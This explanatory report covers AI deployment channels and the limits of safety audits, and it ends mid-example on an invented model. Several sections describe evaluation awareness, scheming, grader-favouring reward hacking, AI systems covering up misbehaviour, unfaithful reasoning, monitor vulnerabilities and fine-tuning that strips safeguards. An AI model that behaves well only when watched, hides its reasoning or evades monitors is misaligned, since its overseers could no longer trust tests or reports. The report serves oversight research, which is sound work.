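# Choosing how to deploy AI models whose safety is hard to verify: open weights, audited APIs and internal use

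## The three channels and what makes a safety property hard to audit

The AI developer DeepSeek published a risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026. According to the translation in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company wrote that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what terms. A deployment channel is the route by which a finished model comes into use. Broadly, a developer can publish the model for anyone to download, run it on servers and give outsiders access, or keep it for its own staff. The choice is hard because the developer usually has to make it before anyone can establish that the model is safe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to establish some kinds of safety.

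### The channels and the forms between them

Training produces mostly a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Computing them is most of the cost of building the model. **Open weights** means publishing that file so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call such models open source, which overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

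"Anyone" is also too broad. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release (a component is available) from access (people have the means to use it), and gives the example of an open-weight model that needs more computing power than many researchers have. People who want to misuse a model face the same obstacle. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining these models takes money and skill.

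With a **hosted API** (application programming interface), the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's servers, and other programs send requests to the model and get answers back. A chat website works the same way, except that a person types the requests. The developer can add service-level safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and checks on account holders. These safeguards are separate from the weights, so releasing the weights does not pass them on.

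An **audited API** is a hosted API for which someone outside the company has examined the model, safeguards or operating practices. The term applies whether the auditor spent a week typing prompts or read the training records and interviewed staff, and a customer sending requests would notice no difference.

**Internal deployment** means that only the company that built a model uses it, for example in its own research and coding. The model may write software and run experiments all day, with permissions on the company's systems that no outside customer would get.

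Several other forms fall between these, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes model release as a gradient. Staged release widens access in steps, and the developer decides at each step whether to continue. The steps can differ in audience (staff, then testers, then the public) or in channel (an API first, the weights later). Staging yields evidence only if the pauses are long enough for problems to surface and the developer is prepared to stop.

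Vetted access is a hosted service for approved applicants, such as security researchers, whose legitimate work can look like misuse to an automatic filter. Download for approved users sends the weights themselves to named parties under a contract. The application form might be identical, but the developer no longer holds the only copy. If one recipient leaks the file or has it stolen, the weights can become available to anyone. Contract terms are a weak substitute for keeping control of the file. For example, Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

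The table shows who can do what. Staged release has no row because a developer that stages a release moves from one row to another.

| Channel | Inspect | Modify | Monitor use | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Nobody centrally; each operator sees its own use | Developer can publish a fix; each operator decides whether to install it | Nobody |
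| Download for approved users | Developer and approved users | Developer and approved users | Each user sees its own use; developer relies on reports | Developer supplies the fix; users install it | Developer can end permission but cannot erase copies |
| Vetted access | Developer; users see inputs and outputs | Developer | Developer, who also knows who the users are | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer |
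| Hosted API | Developer; users see inputs and outputs | Developer; customers within limits it sets | Developer, and any hosting partner | Developer, for everyone at once | Developer |
| Audited API | Developer, and the auditor as far as the agreement allows | Developer; customers within limits it sets | Developer; auditor only if the work continues | Developer, though a patch can date the audit | Developer |
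| Internal deployment | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Of the three channels, open weights let the most people look for flaws in a model but leave the developer least able to act on the flaws they find. Tse and colleagues count outside scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights. Independent researchers can compare a developer's claims with what the model does, and some research on a model's inner workings requires its parameters, which an ordinary API does not provide.

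### Why the order of steps matters

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after release, because anyone who has a copy can keep copying it indefinitely. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" for this reason, and Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button".

A developer that keeps its model closed today can still release the weights next year, but it cannot take them back once they are published. This makes waiting valuable if the developer might learn something in the meantime that would change its decision. Otherwise, the delay only keeps the model from outside users. Waiting is therefore hard to justify for safety properties that tests cannot settle, unless someone can explain how the developer will learn more about them.

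Releasing a model's weights also limits later repairs. The host of an API can fix a flaw for every customer, but Tse and colleagues note that a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. They conclude that a developer should set the capability levels that trigger concern lower for open weights, because fewer defences remain if the pre-release judgement was wrong.

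Still, withdrawing a hosted model restores control over the model but cannot undo the answers it has already given. The developer also cannot guarantee that a closed model will stay closed, since someone may steal the weights. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers' safety policies commit them to protecting weights from increasingly sophisticated thieves. The developer's lack of control over released weights can also be an advantage for users. A hospital running its own copy keeps its patients' data on its own premises, and no vendor can switch the model off.

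### Three kinds of safety property

A safety property is hard to audit when affordable tests cannot establish whether a model has it. Whether a model is safe depends on several questions, and tests can answer some of them much better than others. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek similarly divides its own testing into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the protective measures work.

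**Dangerous capability** is the harm a competent person could get a model to do, such as breaking into a computer network. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the capability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. The developers' policies that METR compared therefore include evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

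For open weights, this means worst-case testing, in which the developer removes the safeguards and trains the model further for harmful tasks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI did this under controlled conditions with its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Such a result gives a lower bound on the model's capability, and that bound is close to the true level if the testers were about as skilled and well funded as the attackers will be. Cost can still limit such testing, because a realistic test of whether a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory needs novices and a laboratory.

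**Robustness of safeguards** is how much effort it takes to get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. The effort depends on who is trying and what access they have. An attacker using a hosted API can send requests and risks losing the account, while an attacker with the weights can retrain the model for as long as they like. Testers who get through show that the safeguard can fail, but a fortnight of unsuccessful attempts shows only that it withstood those people using those methods for that long. This result is useful but goes out of date, since methods for getting round safeguards keep pace with the safeguards, according to Özcan and colleagues.

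Open weights also make safety harder to audit because well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Özcan and colleagues report that standard evaluations often miss the change. The developer tests only the original model, although the public can also run any altered version that someone makes.

**Behaviour when unobserved** is what a model does when nobody is checking, or when nothing in its input suggests that anybody is. This differs from capability. 刘 (Liu, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive and one that is able to but has no inclination to. A tester can demonstrate the ability by asking the model to deceive, but the inclination is much harder to test for, because every test is an observation and a model may have evaluation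 awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much this costs. Say a developer puts the chance that its model has some dangerous capability at 20%, and has a test that would catch the capability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The model passes. The chance that it has the capability anyway is now

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 5%.

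Take the same starting figure, 20%, for a tendency to misbehave when unobserved. Suppose that a model with this tendency would recognise the test 95% of the time and behave well whenever it did, and would give itself away the rest of the time. After a pass the chance is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19%.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the test. Running it a hundred more times doesn't help much if every run shares whatever feature revealed the first one as a test. The developer needs a different type of evidence, for instance from real use or from the model's internals.

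This problem is not specific to any one channel. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (people losing the ability to steer or stop an AI system) out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does. DeepSeek does assess loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The two positions are compatible because a model's hidden tendencies may be equally uncertain wherever it runs, while the channel still determines who can notice them and who could then switch the model off.

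### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* before they buy it, as when a shopper measures a desk in the shop. They can judge an *experience good*, such as a melon, once they use it. They may never be able to judge a *credence good*. For example, after a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the driver still does not know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

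An AI model has all three kinds of quality. Buyers can see its price before they sign up, and they can tell whether it writes decent code after a few weeks of work. Most will never learn from using it whether it would behave differently when unobserved or give way to a determined attacker, which makes these credence qualities. Unlike in the car repair example, the people harmed by a misused model may have had no part in the sale.

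A year without catastrophic misuse is some evidence of safety, so Özcan and colleagues go a bit far in warning that the absence of such misuse so far "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". But the evidence is about last year's models and attackers, and we can learn little from it about events so rare that a year would probably have passed without one anyway.

The deployment channel can change which category a quality falls into. A buyer with its own testers and hardware can download an open-weight model and test its capabilities before relying on it, so for that buyer capability is close to a search quality. A small firm without those resources has to take the same model's capabilities on trust.

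### Hidden knowledge and shared ignorance

When buyers cannot judge a model's safety, the developer may or may not be able to, and both situations look the same to the buyer. Much of the economics of quality starts from hidden knowledge, where the developer knows the quality and the buyer does not. The other possibility is shared ignorance, where neither of them knows.

We can distinguish hidden knowledge from shared ignorance by asking what would happen if the developer published every test result and internal memo it has. The problem is hidden knowledge if a competent reader could then tell whether the model is safe in the respect at issue, and shared ignorance if the reader would be as unsure as the developer's own staff.

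DeepSeek in 2025 is at least a partial example of hidden knowledge. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks, at a time when American developers announced such findings and Chinese developers did not. DeepSeek's users were not told what it had learned. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. An outsider cannot tell whether the company behind such a release kept its evaluation private or never ran one. A company may even prefer not to run an evaluation if a bad result would oblige it to act, in which case it has chosen ignorance and has no knowledge to hide.

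A developer typically knows a lot about its model's capabilities, less about how long its safeguards will hold, and perhaps hardly more than its customers about how the model behaves when unobserved. What an audit can achieve therefore depends on the property being audited. An auditor with good access can tell buyers what the developer knows and can discover things the developer overlooked. But where no existing test would settle the question, the auditor does not know the answer either, and a certificate would make buyers more confident without giving them any new information.

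## Establishing what can be verified, and by whom

Before choosing a deployment channel, a developer needs to know which claims about its model others could check. That depends heavily on what access they have. In a month of studying the same model, a tester with only a customer's account can gather very different evidence from one who works in the developer's office with access to the weights and training logs.

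### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the vocabulary of software testing to AI audits. With *black-box access*, an auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. *Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *White-box access* covers the whole model, including its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. The paper adds its own category, *outside-the-box access*, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests.

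Querying a model can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A black-box auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters a lot if the developer later publishes the weights, since the weights don't include the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

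*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internals. That seems right, but the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This assumes that the model responds to tests as it does to other requests, and that customers get the version the auditor queried.

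White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a black-box tester has to guess. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a person would rarely find them by hand. Fine-tuning shows whether safety training removed an ability or only suppressed it, so worst-case testing of open weights relies on fine-tuning.

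Internal access can also provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the person it is talking to. An auditor could compare a model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but this would only cover the answers sampled. If a classifier reading the model's internal states can't distinguish the two groups, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers on that basis. A weak classifier would also find no difference, so the strength of this evidence depends on the classifier's quality. Researchers have traced a model's full computation only for simple tasks, so the method is promising but not yet practical.

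Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that no amount of access to the model would show them, such as whether the developer ran the tests it describes or dropped the ones that went badly. For its review of a risk report that Anthropic piloted in 2025, METR used internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor who relies on such evidence has to trust that the documents are complete and the staff are candid.

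Developers worry that auditors with deep access will leak something. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or having the auditors work on site in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. The worry about leaks is reasonable. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

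### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

With any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (For *n* clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.)

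In a service with 100 million uses a day, the bound allows 0.0003 × 100,000,000 = 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from several thousand. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing this test, and would then fail around 1,000 times a day.

The auditor would need 300 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. That is three days of the service's entire traffic, and someone or something would have to judge every answer correctly. This may be feasible for short answers that a program can mark, but it is not feasible for tasks that take a model hours to complete and an expert even longer to assess.

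Whether 30,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on the kind of failure. A service can tolerate that many clumsy answers, but not that many usable sets of instructions for making a weapon. Completing 10,000 clean trials therefore provides the least assurance about the failures that developers worry about most.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more information than the 100 questions alone, and 100 trials without a failure can only bound the failure rate at 3%.

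### Why real use differs from the test set

Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The calculation above assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which test sets rarely are. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind that the test's writers never thought of, and the model fails on 10% of those. The model passes the test every time but fails 100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10,000 times a day in service.

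Some users also look for failures. An attacker who finds one prompt that works will reuse and share it, so the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to the rate under attack. Attackers don't need the target's weights to find such a prompt. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts that researchers had computed on an open model.

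A model's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. A model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage when it can run commands and work unsupervised for a day. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined.

A hosted service can narrow the gap by drawing test cases from its traffic, as far as its privacy terms allow. A developer that has published weights can't do this for copies that other people run, so its pre-release tests matter more.

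### Models that recognise tests

Better sampling doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. In joint work described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), OpenAI and Apollo, which tests models for deception, demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. They also found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for or what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. This may explain the first finding, because such training rewards a model for working out what its grader is looking for.

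The previous section's upper bound can be far too low if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 trials but recognises 95% of them as tests. Only the other 500 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 500, and the possible failures a day rise from 30,000 to 600,000. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the 500 trials resemble real use.

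It also complicates attempts to fix bad behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI have stress-tested training designed to stop *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that schemes less in tests after such training may have lost the tendency, or it may have become better at spotting tests.

One way to tell them apart is to read what the model writes while it works. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes a model writes that it thinks it is being tested. Counting these remarks gives a minimum for how often it recognises tests, since it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors search the same text for signs of deception.

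This evidence is useful only if the reasoning is *legible* (people can understand it) and *faithful* (it reflects what actually produced the answer). METR argued for preserving both properties in March 2025, but neither is guaranteed. Casper and colleagues had already reported that when language models explain their decisions on request, the explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable could make this worse, because the model might learn to omit incriminating reasoning without changing its behavior.

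By October 2026 METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their monitoring tools as they would critical security systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research, found several others.

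So a model's written reasoning is now much better evidence of misbehavior than of good behavior. An auditor can act on a written plan to deceive the developer, but reasoning that contains no such plan proves much less. Apollo Research is now investigating four questions inside OpenAI, including whether auditors could detect the relevant reasoning at all.

### Proving that the served model is the audited one

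An audit covers one model in one set-up, and customers may be using a different model or set-up. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem *configuration drift*. The weights can stay the same while the developer rewrites the standing instructions, loosens a filter, connects a new tool or sends some requests to a cheaper model. Any of these can change how risky the service is. Developers also keep many versions of a model at once, and the auditor may have seen the best-behaved one.

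Users of open weights can easily verify that they have the file the developer tested if the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A download that produces the same code is the same file. Users can't use the hash to evaluate copies that other people have modified.

It doesn't help an API customer, who never sees the file. An auditor can instead build a *statistical signature* of the model by sending it a fixed set of prompts many times and recording how often each answer appears. If the public service later produces a clearly different pattern, something has changed. But a small change may not show up, and a dishonest developer could recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to the audited model.

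*Hardware attestation* would be stronger evidence. A chip measures the software and weights loaded onto it and signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone can then compare the signed measurement with the hash of the audited model. This works only if the chip is genuine, its key is still secret, and the measurement covers the filters and instructions as well as the weights. Even then, it would prove only which model is running, not that the model is safe.

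*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties and making audits verifiable among the field's unsolved problems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected audits using statistical signatures to be practical by mid-2026. They judged audits based on hardware attestation infeasible at the time, and thought these would be possible by late 2027 only if large investments began soon. On that timetable, an API customer in December 2026 would still rely on statistical signatures and the developer's own claims.

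### Who audits now

Brundage and colleagues found that third-party evaluators of AI companies usually work under custom, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see, and that they depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

**Government institutes** in the United States and the United Kingdom have run pilot tests with developers. They are publicly funded, so they don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. But where no law compels access, they have to negotiate what they may examine and publish, and readers of the results often can't tell what the agreement excluded.

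**METR** is a nonprofit whose August 2026 funding update reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. Developers give it access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models). METR sometimes reviews a developer's own argument that a model is safe, which is easier than building an independent case but depends more on the evidence the developer selected. Such reviews can still be critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that this part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, a staff survey that Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

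Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let them in, but have since interpreted the promise differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted information.

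Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest.

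*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first major product of METR's access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, though that is easier than judging the model themselves. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication wouldn't have settled the matter either.

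Payment is a separate problem. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation, while the nonprofits Anthropic was talking to would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard this arrangement appears not to meet.

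OpenAI chose a narrower approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will observe training. METR will decide for itself what to investigate as it looks for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and it will assess OpenAI's ability to catch such behaviour.

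ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with the responsible staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement limits it to examining the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and to speaking with employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish independent conclusions and explain the conditions it worked under, but OpenAI can restrict which supporting evidence it includes.

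Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Judging by the published terms, this criticism is right, because an auditor who has to agree the questions in advance will struggle to find a problem that neither side expected.

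### How much confidence an audit deserves

"Audited" can describe any of these arrangements, so buyers need a way to tell them apart. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The table summarises the levels as described in the paper by Brundage and colleagues, who stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access and length | Estimated cost | Can detect | Can miss |
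|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, logs, safety documents and staff interviews; months | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
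| AAL-3 | All models, processes and relevant staff; several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections as well; continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

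Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR's new access at Anthropic goes well beyond that, but it can't amount to AAL-3 because AAL-3 requires authority to examine anything, and METR can't examine the model's architecture. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would also have to fund the audit, as happens in some other industries.

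They also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. If a developer updates its service every week, a million-dollar audit could expire before the report is published. They therefore propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically and monitoring the service itself continuously.

### What outsiders can verify in each channel

In the table below, a property is *verifiable* if an outsider with the access described can determine whether it holds using reasonable resources. It is *partly verifiable* if the outsider can find problems but not rule them out. The internal deployment column applies only if the company has let in an embedded evaluator; without one, outsiders can verify nothing in it.

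| Property | Open weights | Hosted API, customer access only | Audited API | Internal deployment with an embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a particular dangerous capability | Verifiable by anyone with the skill and hardware | Partly verifiable; filters may hide it | Verifiable if the auditor can switch the filters off | Verifiable if the agreement covers that model |
| The model lacks the capability | Partly verifiable; fine-tuning makes the search stronger | Partly verifiable, but weakly | Partly verifiable | Partly verifiable |
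| Safeguards withstand attack | Verifiable, usually with a bad result: further training can strip them out | Partly verifiable; testers risk losing their accounts | Partly verifiable; the result goes out of date | Partly verifiable |
| The model behaves well when unobserved | Not verifiable; outsiders can study its internals | Not verifiable | Not verifiable; internals and logs give clues | Not verifiable; records of real work give better clues |
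| The model in use is the one tested | Verifiable for one's own copy; not for other people's | Partly verifiable by statistical signature | Partly verifiable by signature and company records | Partly verifiable; many versions may be running |
| What people use the model for | Not verifiable | Not verifiable | Partly verifiable if the auditor can see usage records | Partly verifiable from internal logs |
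| The developer followed its own safety procedures | Not verifiable from the weights | Not verifiable | Partly verifiable with documents and interviews | Partly verifiable with documents and interviews |

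## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer thinking of publishing a model's weights has to judge both how the model behaves now and what other people could turn it into. Before deciding, the developer can test the model without its service-level safeguards, test it again after further training for harmful tasks, and then compare the results with those of models that people can already get.

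### Testing the bare model, then the worst case

Testing the model without its filters takes little effort, because the developer only has to switch them off and repeat the tests it ran on the hosted service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will do this before any open-weight release. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever a model's training, tools or release mode changes materially. Releasing the weights changes the release mode, so under that rule a good result from the hosted service doesn't remove the need to test the weights.

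Worst-case testing is harder because the developer has to decide how determined an attacker to imitate. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money and expertise rival the developer's own. Testing against the last group makes sense even when nearly everyone who downloads the model belongs to the first, because a single capable group can publish an altered version for ordinary users to download.

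OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the main precedent. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then ran the same risk tests on the retrained versions and on other open and closed models.

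The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below "High", its threshold for serious concern. So even the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could produce stayed under that threshold. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

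This is good evidence of what attackers could do with the model in August 2025, since few of them could train a model better than OpenAI can. But it covers only two kinds of harm, leaving out manipulation and loss of control. It also becomes less reliable over time, because the weights stay public while attackers' tools improve. Someone in 2027 could connect the model to software that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, which may have biased its testing.

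Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights, but attackers who can retrain the model better than the developer did may be able to extract more.

### Comparing the model with what people already have

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Suppose a hostile team can complete 45 of 100 test attacks with the best existing open model and could complete 50 with the new one (these numbers are invented). The marginal risk comes from the extra five. Tse and colleagues consider an open model's added risk minimal if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what people can already do.

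The result depends heavily on the baseline. The developer should retrain the older open model in the same way as the new one, or the comparison will exaggerate the difference. "Closed models can already do this" is a good argument for release only if attackers can get the closed models to do it. Suppose the leading closed model could complete 70 of the attacks with its safeguards off, but its public service refuses most of them. An open model that completes 65 is less capable, but releasing it would still let attackers complete 20 more than they could with any model they could use before.

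Small increases also add up. If five successive releases each enabled the public to carry out five more attacks, the total would rise from 45 to 70. Tse and colleagues warn about this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

Comparing a model's risk with that of models already available also doesn't reward caution. One reason gpt-oss added so little risk was that DeepSeek and Alibaba had just released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. If every developer measures itself against the others, the least careful one sets the standard. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision, because withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But a developer also needs an absolute limit on risk, which is much harder to set.

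### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses both kinds of limit. The company offers its models through its website and API and as downloadable weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. The policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, so a model can be approved for one but not the other.

The company assesses four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes self-replication and self-improvement. In each area, it compares the new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models available through an API. It does not rely on overall rank because, as Exame explains, a model can trail the leaders in broad evaluations and still be worryingly good at one task.

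| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard release procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigation, testing without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and ethics committee approval |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; ethics committee approval |

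A red line is an outcome the company considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that outcome and the risk that remains after mitigation. DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company as saying it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Two competent committees could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether the margin is sufficient.

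DeepSeek's own committee makes the decision. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the committee has at least seven members and may include outside experts, and that the company will review its AI risk management policy at least once a year. DeepSeek says it will keep the staff who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who manage releases.

Each DeepSeek model card (the document that accompanies a release) will state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models. Those are the analyses outsiders would most need, and keeping them internal leaves buyers without information that DeepSeek could have shared.

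It is still an improvement on common practice. Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

### An average model with one dangerous strength

Heron, an invented model, is average on general benchmarks. It scores well below the strongest open model on chemistry and biology and on manipulation, and about the same on loss of control. Out of 100 cyberattack tasks, the strongest open model completes 45 and the leading closed model completes 70. Heron completes 30 with its website's filters on and 72 without them.

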